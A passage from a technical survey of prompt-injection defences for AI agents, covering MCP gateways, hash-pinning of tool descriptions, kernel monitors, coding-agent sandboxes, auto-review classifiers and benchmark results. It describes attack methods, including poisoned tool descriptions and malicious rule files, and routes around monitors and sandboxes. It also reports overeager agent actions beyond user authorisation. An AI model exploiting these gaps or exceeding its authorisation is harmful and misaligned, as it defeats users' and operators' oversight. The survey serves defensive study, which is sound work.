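Whether a gateway meets Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor depends largely on the systems around it. It can be tamper-proof against the agent if it runs as a separate process that the agent can't modify. Fixed rules can be simple enough to verify, but a detection model inside the gateway can't be. The hardest requirement is that the monitor is always invoked, because a gateway, like Progent's proxy, misses any action that takes another route, such as a command the agent runs on its own machine. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims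 all three properties for ARM, a gateway that also tracks where data came from, but only where ARM is the only path to the tools.

An operator can block routes around the gateway at the network or at the tools. In the Kubernetes design, network rules let the agent connect only to the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up addresses. Podala Narasimha also repeats important rules in Kubernetes itself, so they still apply if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes infrastructure that rejects any request for a change unless the request carries the broker's own credentials.

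### Pinned tool descriptions

Every MCP tool has a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when to use the tool. Whoever runs the tool can therefore put instructions for the model in it. The server can also change the description after the user has approved it, and current clients don't alert the user, according to *MCP-38* (2026). Researchers call this change a "rug pull".

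Pinning is a defence against it. When someone approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In Podala Narasimha's design, a changed fingerprint makes the gateway reject the server or quarantine it for review. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define the property that pinning protects. If $\mathrm{def}_i(t)$ is the definition of tool $t$ at step $i$, then every call to $t$ at that step must satisfy

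$$\mathrm{def}_i(t)=\mathrm{def}_{\text{approved}}(t)$$

Software can check this by comparing $H(\mathrm{def}_i(t))$ with the stored value, where $H$ is a hash function for which it is infeasible to find two texts with the same hash.

Acharya and Gupta compare a tool's fingerprints before each call to it, which may be too late. The model reads the descriptions before it chooses a tool, and *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes attacks in which a poisoned description corrupts the agent's plan even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool. The agent could then make a harmful call to send_money, whose own description hasn't changed. To prevent this, the gateway has to compare fingerprints before it passes any descriptions to the agent.

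Pinning doesn't help if the description was already malicious when someone approved it. A server can also keep the same description and change the code behind it, which Acharya and Gupta consider an open problem. Legitimate updates change the fingerprint too, so each one needs a review.

Acharya and Gupta checked 12 existing defences against a list of 23 kinds of attack on MCP systems and found that none covered more than 34% of the list. They estimate that their own design, which adds permissions, data labels and monitoring to pinning, would cover 91%, but they haven't built it.

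### GatewayBench

The best measurements of gateways come from *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which tested how seven gateways, in their default configurations, present tools to an agent. It did not test policy engines, so the results do not show how well a gateway with strict payment rules would protect a bank.

Four of the gateways are "flattened" and give the agent the full list of tools at the start. The other three are "hierarchical" and give it a few special tools for finding the rest. Enkrypt has the agent work down through layers of servers and tools, Strata lets it search for tools, and Bifrost presents the tools as files that the agent can read and call from code.

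The benchmark has 524 tasks. Of these, 450 come from DTAP, a simulated environment for attacking agents, and are split equally between ordinary tasks, direct injections and indirect injections. They cover customer management, finance and travel. The other 74 are ordinary tasks on real services, which Zheng and colleagues used for a smaller test of three gateways. To imitate a large company, they added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from a pool of 11,118, taken from 251 real servers. Fixed programs judged each task's outcome.

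These are the results for an agent running GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, with no irrelevant tools added:

| Gateway | Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under indirect attack | Direct attack success | Indirect attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Flattened | 85.3% | 60.7% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Agentgateway | Flattened | 86.7% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
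| LiteLLM | Flattened | 87.3% | 57.3% | 40.7% | 46.7% |
| Lunar MCPX | Flattened | 89.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% | 47.3% |
| Enkrypt | Hierarchical | 86.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 38.0% |
| Strata | Hierarchical | 82.0% | 55.3% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| Bifrost | Hierarchical | 86.7% | 62.0% | 45.3% | 21.3% |

Hierarchical gateways reduced the average success rate of indirect attacks from 47.2% to 30.9%, and agents still completed almost as many ordinary tasks. Each figure comes from a single run of 150 tasks, so its margin of error is up to about eight percentage points. Enkrypt's advantage could be partly due to chance, but Bifrost's is too large for that.

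The advantage of hierarchical gateways came entirely from attacks that arrived through the tools the agent was offered. These made up 102 of the 150 indirect attacks, and the other 48 arrived through data that the environment returned. With GPT-5.4, flattened gateways let through an average of 53.9% of the tool attacks, compared with about 31% for hierarchical ones. For attacks through returned data, the two averages were within about three percentage points of each other. A poisoned bill is an attack through returned data, so changing the gateway's design would do little to protect the user who wants to pay it.

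Bifrost did best partly because it shortens tool descriptions to save tokens, which can cut off the malicious part as a side effect. The agent can still request the full text. The attacks were also static, meaning they were not adapted to the defence.

They also tested GPT-5.1, a weaker model, both on the same kit and on OpenClaw, another agent framework:

| Gateway | Ordinary tasks, Agents SDK | Indirect attack success, Agents SDK | Ordinary tasks, OpenClaw | Indirect attack success, OpenClaw |
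|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | 78.0% | 58.7% | 89.3% | 42.7% |
| Agentgateway | 73.3% | 61.3% | 84.0% | 41.3% |
| LiteLLM | 75.3% | 63.3% | 86.0% | 40.7% |
| Lunar MCPX | 74.7% | 58.7% | 87.3% | 45.3% |
| Enkrypt | 23.3% | 11.3% | 63.3% | 17.3% |
| Strata | 59.3% | 32.0% | 80.7% | 18.7% |
| Bifrost | 60.0% | 15.3% | 71.3% | 10.7% |

Enkrypt's 11.3% attack success rate is less impressive given that the agent completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. GPT-5.1 often skipped the tool search and called tools that didn't exist, so it failed at the attacker's goals as well as the user's. On OpenClaw, the same model completed more tasks with every gateway, and indirect attacks succeeded less often with all except Enkrypt.

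Adding irrelevant tools mostly affected the flattened gateways. The averages for GPT-5.4 were:

| Measure | Flattened, none added | Flattened, 1,500 added | Hierarchical, none added | Hierarchical, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Tokens per turn | 8,300 | 233,300 | 9,100 | 12,600 |
| Seconds per task | 20.8 | 64.1 | 30.1 | 38.7 |

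A flattened gateway is faster when there are few tools, because the agent doesn't have to search for them. With thousands of tools, cost alone is a strong reason to prefer a hierarchical one. Adding a search tool to a full list doesn't give the same benefit. GPT-5.4 used AgentCore's search tool in only 19 of 1,800 runs.

### Moving the check into the operating system

Some products run their checks as a library inside the agent's process. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, objects that the library then has no more privilege than the agent, so a compromised process can skip the check or change its result. A gateway that runs separately avoids this problem but still can't stop actions that bypass it. Son addresses both problems by putting the gateway in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files and the network.

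Son built this into Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a restricted environment and can reach the rest of the system only through 18 functions that the kernel provides. Each tool call goes through six checks:

1. whether the request has the right format
2. whether this class of agent may use the tool
3. whether the agent has made too many calls
4. whether the arguments match known attack patterns
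5. whether a language model considers the call dangerous
6. whether the call breaks any of 12 fixed rules

If the model is unavailable, the kernel refuses every call. The other five checks and the log entry take 11.3 microseconds in total. The model check took 358 milliseconds with Qwen2.5-7B on a conventional system. The gateway handles one call at a time, so this would limit it to about 2.8 calls per second. In Anima OS itself, each check took 2.6 seconds in a test with longer prompts.

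The slow check accounted for most of the dangerous calls that the gateway caught. On 101 test calls that Son wrote and labelled, the full gateway caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the model, it caught only 10 of the dangerous calls. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous calls caught with the share of blocked calls that were dangerous, fell from 0.789 to 0.357, which implies that it still wrongly blocked nine harmless calls.

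An earlier version of the paper claimed that the kernel checked all 123 paths from agents to the system. Son withdrew this claim after a new count gave 59 paths. The gateway covers 43 of them, and ten others need no check because they only read harmless information or use no protected resource. The remaining six, which include fetching data and sending messages, still bypass the gateway. Moving a monitor into the kernel makes it hard to tamper with, but someone still has to find and close every path that bypasses it.

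Son argues that the design also meets Anderson's requirement that the monitor can be verified, because the kernel has a single checkpoint for each kind of access. That may be true of the route a call takes, but not of the language model's judgement. Governed MCP also doesn't yet check what tools return, so the text of a poisoned bill would still reach the agent.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) takes a related approach for agents that write software. It intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, and uses a language model to decide whether each new one is safe and necessary for the task. It can therefore block one harmful step inside a script while the rest continues. A gateway in front of the same agent would receive only one call to run the script.

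## Defences for agents that run code

A coding agent edits software and runs text commands through a program called a shell. The shell is a single tool, but a command can run tests, delete a folder, upload a file or do almost anything else, so a list of permitted tools that includes the shell rules out very little. Checking a command is also harder than checking an account number, because a short command can start a program of any length. CaMeL also runs generated code, but its interpreter provides only the tools its policies cover.

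Users' own rules tend to be just as broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits about as much. OpenAI's staff have similar habits with Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file gave permanent approval to a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

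Untrusted text also reaches a coding agent from more places. Suppose a developer at the bank asks an agent to fix the function that reads account numbers from bills, in a project folder called "billing". The agent reads source files by many people, the documentation of outside packages, and error messages that can repeat text from either. It is also supposed to obey rule files such as AGENTS.md, which tell agents how to build and test the project. Then it runs the project's tests and the packages they depend on. Malicious code in a package can do damage without deceiving the model, so defences that only clean text or train the model don't address it.

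OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections its environment provides. Jarmak (2026) adds in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of that access. Running the code in a sandbox removes it regardless of what the agent has read.

### Limits on files

Claude Code and Codex both build their sandboxes on operating system features, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent runs the billing project's tests inside the sandbox.

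1. The agent's software starts the command with a list of folders it may change.
2. Every program that the command starts inherits the same limits.
3. When one of these programs tries to open a file, the operating system applies the limits and refuses anything outside them.

The operating system doesn't interpret the command, so disguising the command makes no difference.

By default, sandboxed commands in both products can write only to the project folder, temporary folders and any folders the user adds. Reading is less restricted. Anthropic states that commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access. Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable.

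Some files inside the project also need protection. A command that could edit the agent's settings could give itself more permissions for the next run. Both products therefore keep their main settings files read-only for sandboxed commands, which helps meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. Codex also makes the project's whole version history folder read-only. Claude Code protects only the parts of that folder that contain settings and scripts that run automatically, so an agent can record its changes without leaving the sandbox.

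### Limits on network destinations

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the internet. It connects to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested host against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty, and in the ordinary manual mode the user decides whether to allow each new host. This blocks some legitimate work. Most database drivers, for example, don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host.

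Codex turns off network access for commands by default. A user who turns it on should also turn on a proxy, because commands can otherwise reach any destination, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The cloud version avoids much of the problem by installing packages in a setup phase with network access, then running the agent offline unless the user changes this. Codex's web search uses OpenAI's own index instead of live pages, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

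When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows connections to the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks some others, including a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that an agent needs limits on both file access and network access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, and without file limits, it could alter the system to get network access.

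A list of allowed hosts limits where code can send data, but not what data it can send. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it can't distinguish a package download from an upload of the bank's source code. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can give attackers a way to steal data, and that sandboxed code may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list.

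Network permissions can also change during a task. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent names the hosts each command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach the hosts, and only while it runs. The permission is very narrow, but a model decides whether to grant it. Codex has named profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as combinations of file and network rules. A developer could choose a read-only profile to inspect the billing project and a wider one to edit it.

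### Credentials kept outside the sandbox

Some commands have to log in, for example to download a private package. If the login token is inside the sandbox, any code that runs there can copy it. Claude Code can "mask" the token to prevent this:

1. The user lists the token and the hosts that may receive it.
2. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder that lasts for one session.
3. A command sends a request containing the placeholder.
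4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token if the request is going to a permitted host.

Masking credentials prevents their theft, as does a gateway that holds them for the agent, but code in the sandbox can still misuse a token at the permitted host. Masking also covers only the credentials the user lists, and it needs an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. If the user asks Claude Code to mask part of a file and it can't find that part, by default on Linux it leaves the real file readable.

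Claude Code's web version limits misuse too. The sandbox holds only a restricted credential for a separate proxy, which checks the destination of any code the agent tries to upload and then attaches the real token. An agent assigned to one branch of a project (a separate line of work) therefore can't change another. Codex's cloud version provides secrets during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This is the simplest protection, but it means the agent can't use those secrets.

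### A sandbox with one folder and one package registry

Suppose the bank gives the agent a strict sandbox based on Claude Code's. Commands can write only to the billing folder and a temporary folder, and they can't read anything else in the developer's home folder. They can connect only to the registry that supplies the project's packages. The proxy holds the registry token, and no command may run outside the sandbox. Suppose also that an attacker controls the commands, through either the agent or a malicious package.

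| What the attacker wants | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's private keys | Blocked | The keys are in the home folder, which Claude Code's default settings would leave readable |
| Send the source code to the attacker's server | Blocked | The server isn't on the list of hosts |
| Change programs elsewhere on the computer | Blocked | They are outside the folders that commands can write to |
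| Loosen the agent's own settings | Blocked | The settings are read-only, even inside the project |
| Delete the project's files | Allowed | The agent needs to be able to change the project |
| Run another malicious package from the registry | Allowed | The registry is on the list, though the package runs under the same limits |
| Upload the source code to the registry | Allowed by the sandbox | The proxy checks the host, not the direction of the traffic |
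| Make the billing function return the wrong account number | Allowed | Editing that function is the task |

The bank can reduce some of the remaining risks. It can keep a copy of the project elsewhere to restore anything the agent deletes, and give the agent a registry token that permits only downloads so that it can't publish packages. The altered billing function is more serious. It does no harm inside the sandbox, but it could send payments to the wrong account once the bank deploys it. The sandbox can't detect the error, so someone has to find it through tests or code review.

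### Actions outside the sandbox

Anderson's requirement that a monitor is always invoked is harder to meet. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file tools, its web tools and any local MCP servers run outside it. On Windows, it works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user or an administrator has configured Claude Code to exit instead.

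Commands can also run outside the sandbox by design. When a command fails inside it, Claude may retry the command outside. A person or a classifier usually decides whether to allow the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. A strict setting turns these retries off. Users can also exempt tools from the sandbox, and some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside it. An exempted command runs with the user's full access, so Anthropic warns against exempting tools that run files the agent can edit.

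Flaws in the software are a further risk. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported bypasses in leading coding agents, and *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* (The Information) reported a weakness common to the four products.

A developer can close many of the gaps by running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, so that the boundary also covers the file tools and local servers. But the boundary doesn't protect what is inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

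### How many approvals remain

An agent in a sandbox needs fewer approvals because most actions can run inside it. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode, but a second model, called Auto-review, judged them instead. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore cut interruptions from 720 to three, a factor of 240, and they put the usual factor at about 200. The figures depend heavily on the work and the settings, since a project that constantly needs new hosts will produce many more requests.

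The permission prompts that a model replaces may not have provided much protection. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, although they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

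These results are much worse than the 90% that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed for an attentive reviewer. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have taken less care than a developer with something to lose, so the true rate for a bank's staff could be higher.

### Automatic review of commands

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode handles actions.

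1. Before the agent reads a tool result, a probe checks it for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.
2. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code immediately allows tools that only read, and commands that match the user's narrow rules. It ignores rules broad enough to let any code run.
3. It also allows edits to files inside the project.
4. Everything else, including other shell commands, goes to a classifier. A fast check answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
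5. If the fast check says to block, the same model reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like Shavit's reviewer, it receives no tool results, so it can't check where a value came from. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so they can't influence its decision about an action.

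Anthropic measured the fast check alone and then both checks together:

| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, with no attacker involved. Written reasoning removed most false alarms but also let through some dangerous actions, because it can only overturn a decision to block. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is about 9% to 30%.

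Later tests gave broadly similar results. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, then inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had kept back from Anthropic. The new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

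Auto-review in Codex judges only requests to leave the sandbox and certain other tool calls that already need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a change of reviewer rather than a grant of permission. The reviewing model receives the planned action and recent context, then assesses the risk and how clearly the user authorised the action. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs clear authorisation for high-risk ones, and must refuse critical ones. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

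In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, it missed 9.8% of injections. They say that most of these misses were cases Auto-review classified as too minor to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%.

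The two companies used different tests, so these figures don't establish which reviewer is better. Neither is close to a guarantee. In further testing, Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They don't expect this kind of system ever to give deterministic guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

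The products differ most in what they do by default:

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Network access for commands | Unrestricted by the operating system unless the sandbox is on | Off |
| Who reviews risky actions | A model, on individual and team plans | The user |
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reading and editing inside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox and some tool calls |
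| What the reviewing model receives | User messages and tool calls | The planned action and recent context |

With these defaults, Codex relies first on a fixed boundary, while Claude Code relies first on a model's judgement. A user can combine a sandbox with automatic review in either product, which is safer because the sandbox may still block a command that the model wrongly approves. Neither combination examines ordinary edits inside the project, so the altered billing function would pass through both layers, as it would through the strict sandbox alone.

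### Testing the permissions that rule files request

A sandbox can also help find malicious instructions before anyone uses them. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent needs the permissions that a project's rule file requests. In the main example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the rule file also contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server.

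1. A language model turns the upload instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server.
2. The agent carries out the task in a sandbox that grants all three, as well as the basic permissions the task needs.
3. It repeats the task from the same starting point three times, each time with one permission missing. The rule file stays the same.
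4. The same tests check the finished code after every run. The developer, not the rule file, decides what they check.
5. If the code passes with and without a permission, Aletheia reports that permission as unnecessary and the rule file as suspicious.

Let $C$ be the sandbox with every requested permission and $C^{-p}$ the sandbox without permission $p$. Write $Y$ and $Y^{-p}$ for the code that the agent produces in each, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of operations that a sandbox allows. Then $p$ is unnecessary for the task if

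$$\mathrm{Pass}(Y)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{Pass}(Y^{-p})\;\wedge\;\mathcal{A}(C^{-p})\subsetneq\mathcal{A}(C)$$

The last condition is that removing the permission must have an effect. If the rule file also includes a request for access to the whole folder containing the archive, the archive is still accessible after its own permission is removed, so a successful run proves nothing.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the test and three of 85 harmless ones. The whole process took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 per harmless file. A file that requests $n$ permissions needs $n+1$ runs, so files that request more permissions cost more.

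The perfect detection rate is due in large part to the choice of task. Every run used the same task, renaming a function, which needs little beyond editing a file, so almost any further request would look unnecessary, including a legitimate rule about publishing a new release. Shi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing each rule file on tasks that match its purpose. They used only one model and did not adapt the attacks to Aletheia.

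The results also apply to one permission at a time. If a rule file requests two editing programs and either can do the job, Aletheia will report both as unnecessary, although the agent may need one of them. A failed run doesn't prove that a permission is necessary, since the agent may have failed for another reason. If a malicious rule requests no additional access, Aletheia has nothing to remove. For example, an instruction to change how the billing function reads account numbers needs only permission to edit that function, which the developer has already given.

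## Benchmark tests of the defences against each other

Most of the results so far come from a defence's own developers, who chose the model, the tasks and the attacks. A bank can't use such results to judge whether CaMeL would protect it better than Progent. Several teams have since each tested many defences under one set-up. Their rankings differ, mostly because the teams used different kinds of task and attackers of different strength.

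### Nine defences on three benchmarks

In November 2025, Ji and colleagues tested nine defences on three benchmarks: AgentDojo; InjecAgent, which tests single tool calls; and ASB, in which the attacker controls some of the tools. Eight of the defences ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The attack success rates below are averages over 11 fixed attack templates. Benign utility, tokens and time were measured on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attack present. Tokens and time are shown as multiples of the undefended agent's figures.

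| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69% | 80.41% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LlamaFirewall (AlignmentCheck) | 9.13% | 77.32% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Progent, model-written rules | 4.63% | 77.32% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| CaMeL, without its manual configuration | 4.81% | 59.79% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Tool filter | 4.59% | 70.10% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| MELON | 2.67% | 72.07% | 6.7 | 2.8 |
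| Task Shield | 0.43% | 83.51% | 62.5 | 3.5 |
| IsolateGPT | 0.12% | 37.11% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| ACE | 0.10% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Progent, hand-written rules | 0.00% | 72.17% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Task Shield stopped nearly every attack and completed three more tasks than the undefended agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its drawback is that it uses many tokens. IsolateGPT was about as secure but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

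The 0% attack success rate for Progent's hand-written rules covers only AgentDojo and ASB, and the people who wrote the rules already knew a great deal about the tasks. A bank's staff can't write rules for each customer's request in advance, so the model-written rules, which let through 4.63% of attacks, are closer to what a general assistant would use.

CaMeL's 4.81% is also not a fair measure of the full system. Ji and colleagues tested its fixed plans and isolated reader but switched off every part that a person has to configure, so it lacked its full protection. Its loss of usefulness varied widely by type of task. It completed 72.5% of workspace tasks, compared with 75% for the undefended agent, but only 25% of travel tasks, compared with 70%.

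The averages also depend on the mix of benchmarks, because they pool all the runs and ASB supplies about 63% of them. CaMeL let through 1.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 7.2% on ASB, where the attacker's tools closely resemble legitimate ones. LlamaFirewall let through 1.7% and 13.8%, respectively. For a bank that chooses every tool itself, the AgentDojo figures are more relevant.

The ninth defence, Meta SecAlign, changes the model itself, so Ji and colleagues compared its version of Llama 3.1 8B with the unmodified model. Attack success fell from 45.91% to 11.77%, and benign utility stayed just under 30%.

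### Six causes of failure

Two of the researchers independently read the logs of all the successful attacks and then settled their disagreements. They found six causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Loose control over which tool runs | ACE needed market data and picked an attacker's tool with a similar function |
| Loose control over arguments | IsolateGPT's plan for a refund allowed a payment, and injected text changed who received it |
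| Incomplete isolation | An error message carried part of a restaurant review to CaMeL's planner, which then booked the attacker's hotel |
| Wrong judgements by a checking model | LlamaFirewall accepted the opening of an account as a possible step towards comparing investments |
| Gaps in the policy | Progent's model-written rules for a payment left out the recipient |
| Training that does not carry over | Meta SecAlign had learned mainly from documents, which probably prepared it poorly for tool results |

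The gap in Progent's rules appeared in the bill-paying task. The model that wrote the policy correctly limited which file the agent could read, but it let send_money pay anyone, so whoever wrote the bill could choose the recipient. Ji and colleagues blame the policy rather than Progent's design, which can express the missing condition. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help a user who relies on a model to write the policy.

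### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI to supply the context-dependent tasks that most benchmarks leave out. It covers five kinds of task, and they ran eight defences on it with GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON were among the strongest, with these results:

| The user's task | The attacker's aim | Attack success with Progent and MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool the user has named | A different tool | Near zero |
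| Copy a value from a document into a tool call | A false value, such as another account number | Little better than with no defence |
| Choose between two actions according to a document | The wrong action | Little better than with no defence |
| Work something out from a document, such as the lowest price | The wrong answer | Little better than with no defence |
| Follow the instructions in a document | An action beyond what the user meant to allow | Near zero |

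Both defences check whether a call is acceptable. In the three middle rows, the harmful call uses a tool the user wanted, and only the reasoning behind it is wrong. The altered account number on the bill belongs in the second row. Progent had good results, but it completed fewer than 30% of tasks when nobody was attacking. Defences that only change the prompt kept the agent useful but barely reduced the attacks.

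*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses longer tasks, which take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 security cases. In every task, the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout. ROPE's developers also tested their system on this benchmark.

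They tested ten defences. Except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right, the results below are for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
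| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Nearly all the low attack success rates in this table came from agents that did very little. CaMeL's fixed program suited none of these tasks, so the agent completed none of them and carried out no attacks. The tool filter removed tools that the agent later needed. PIGuard and ProtectAI treated helpful instructions as attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did not interfere when there was no attack, but when there was one, the software discarded the whole tool result, including the information the task required.

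DRIFT did best among the defences that control actions. It draws up a plan and a set of constraints at the start, then uses a model to decide whether to accept later departures from the plan. Some of the researchers behind AgentDyn also developed DRIFT, but they developed PIGuard too, which did badly.

Meta SecAlign offered the best balance. However, its attack success rate was only slightly below the 11.9% of the ordinary Llama model it came from, and that Llama model completed just 10% of tasks, so it is hard to tell from this comparison how much the training helped.

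AgentDyn's choice of tasks is as one-sided as AgentDojo's. All 60 of its tasks require a change of plan, whereas few of AgentDojo's do. CaMeL would impair a bank assistant that mostly pays named bills far less than this table suggests. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so the results exclude any benefit from human approval. They used one standard attack template, which they acknowledge is weak against the newest models.

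### Agents that work through a shell

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool is a shell that runs one command per turn. The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 56 attacks, which aim to steal credentials, corrupt data, gain extra permissions, disable safeguards or install malicious packages. Without added defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across 19 models.

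To compare defences, they selected 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The attack success rates are therefore much higher than in the benchmark as a whole:

| Defence | Average attack success rate, five models |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Telling the agent to obey only the user's request, with a reminder after each result | 14.3% |
| Labelled delimiters around each result, with a reminder | 25.7% |
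| Rewriting each result in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

Delimiters did almost nothing in the AgentDojo tests but cut attack success by more than half here. The reminder after each marked result may explain part of the difference. The repeated instruction was the most effective defence. It raised the share of tasks completed by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 17 points for Gemma 3 12B. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are classifiers for harmful conversation, so their poor results don't show that detectors built for injections would do poorly. Some defences ran on fewer tasks than others, so small differences are unreliable.

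Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and CaMeL to the shell and compared them with undefended agents on the same 200 combinations of task and attack. Neither defence measurably reduced attack success for any of the five models. With Progent, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three of the other four models completed about two-thirds to three-quarters fewer tasks.

The tested versions of Progent and CaMeL were simplified. The team rebuilt Progent's rules to work on shell commands and kept only CaMeL's central idea, a data policy derived from the user's request. Both systems were designed for tools with separate names and arguments, and a shell command gives them much less to check. The results are a reason to redesign a tool policy before moving it to a shell, but they don't measure the original systems. Meta SecAlign, which needed no such adaptation, reduced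 the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

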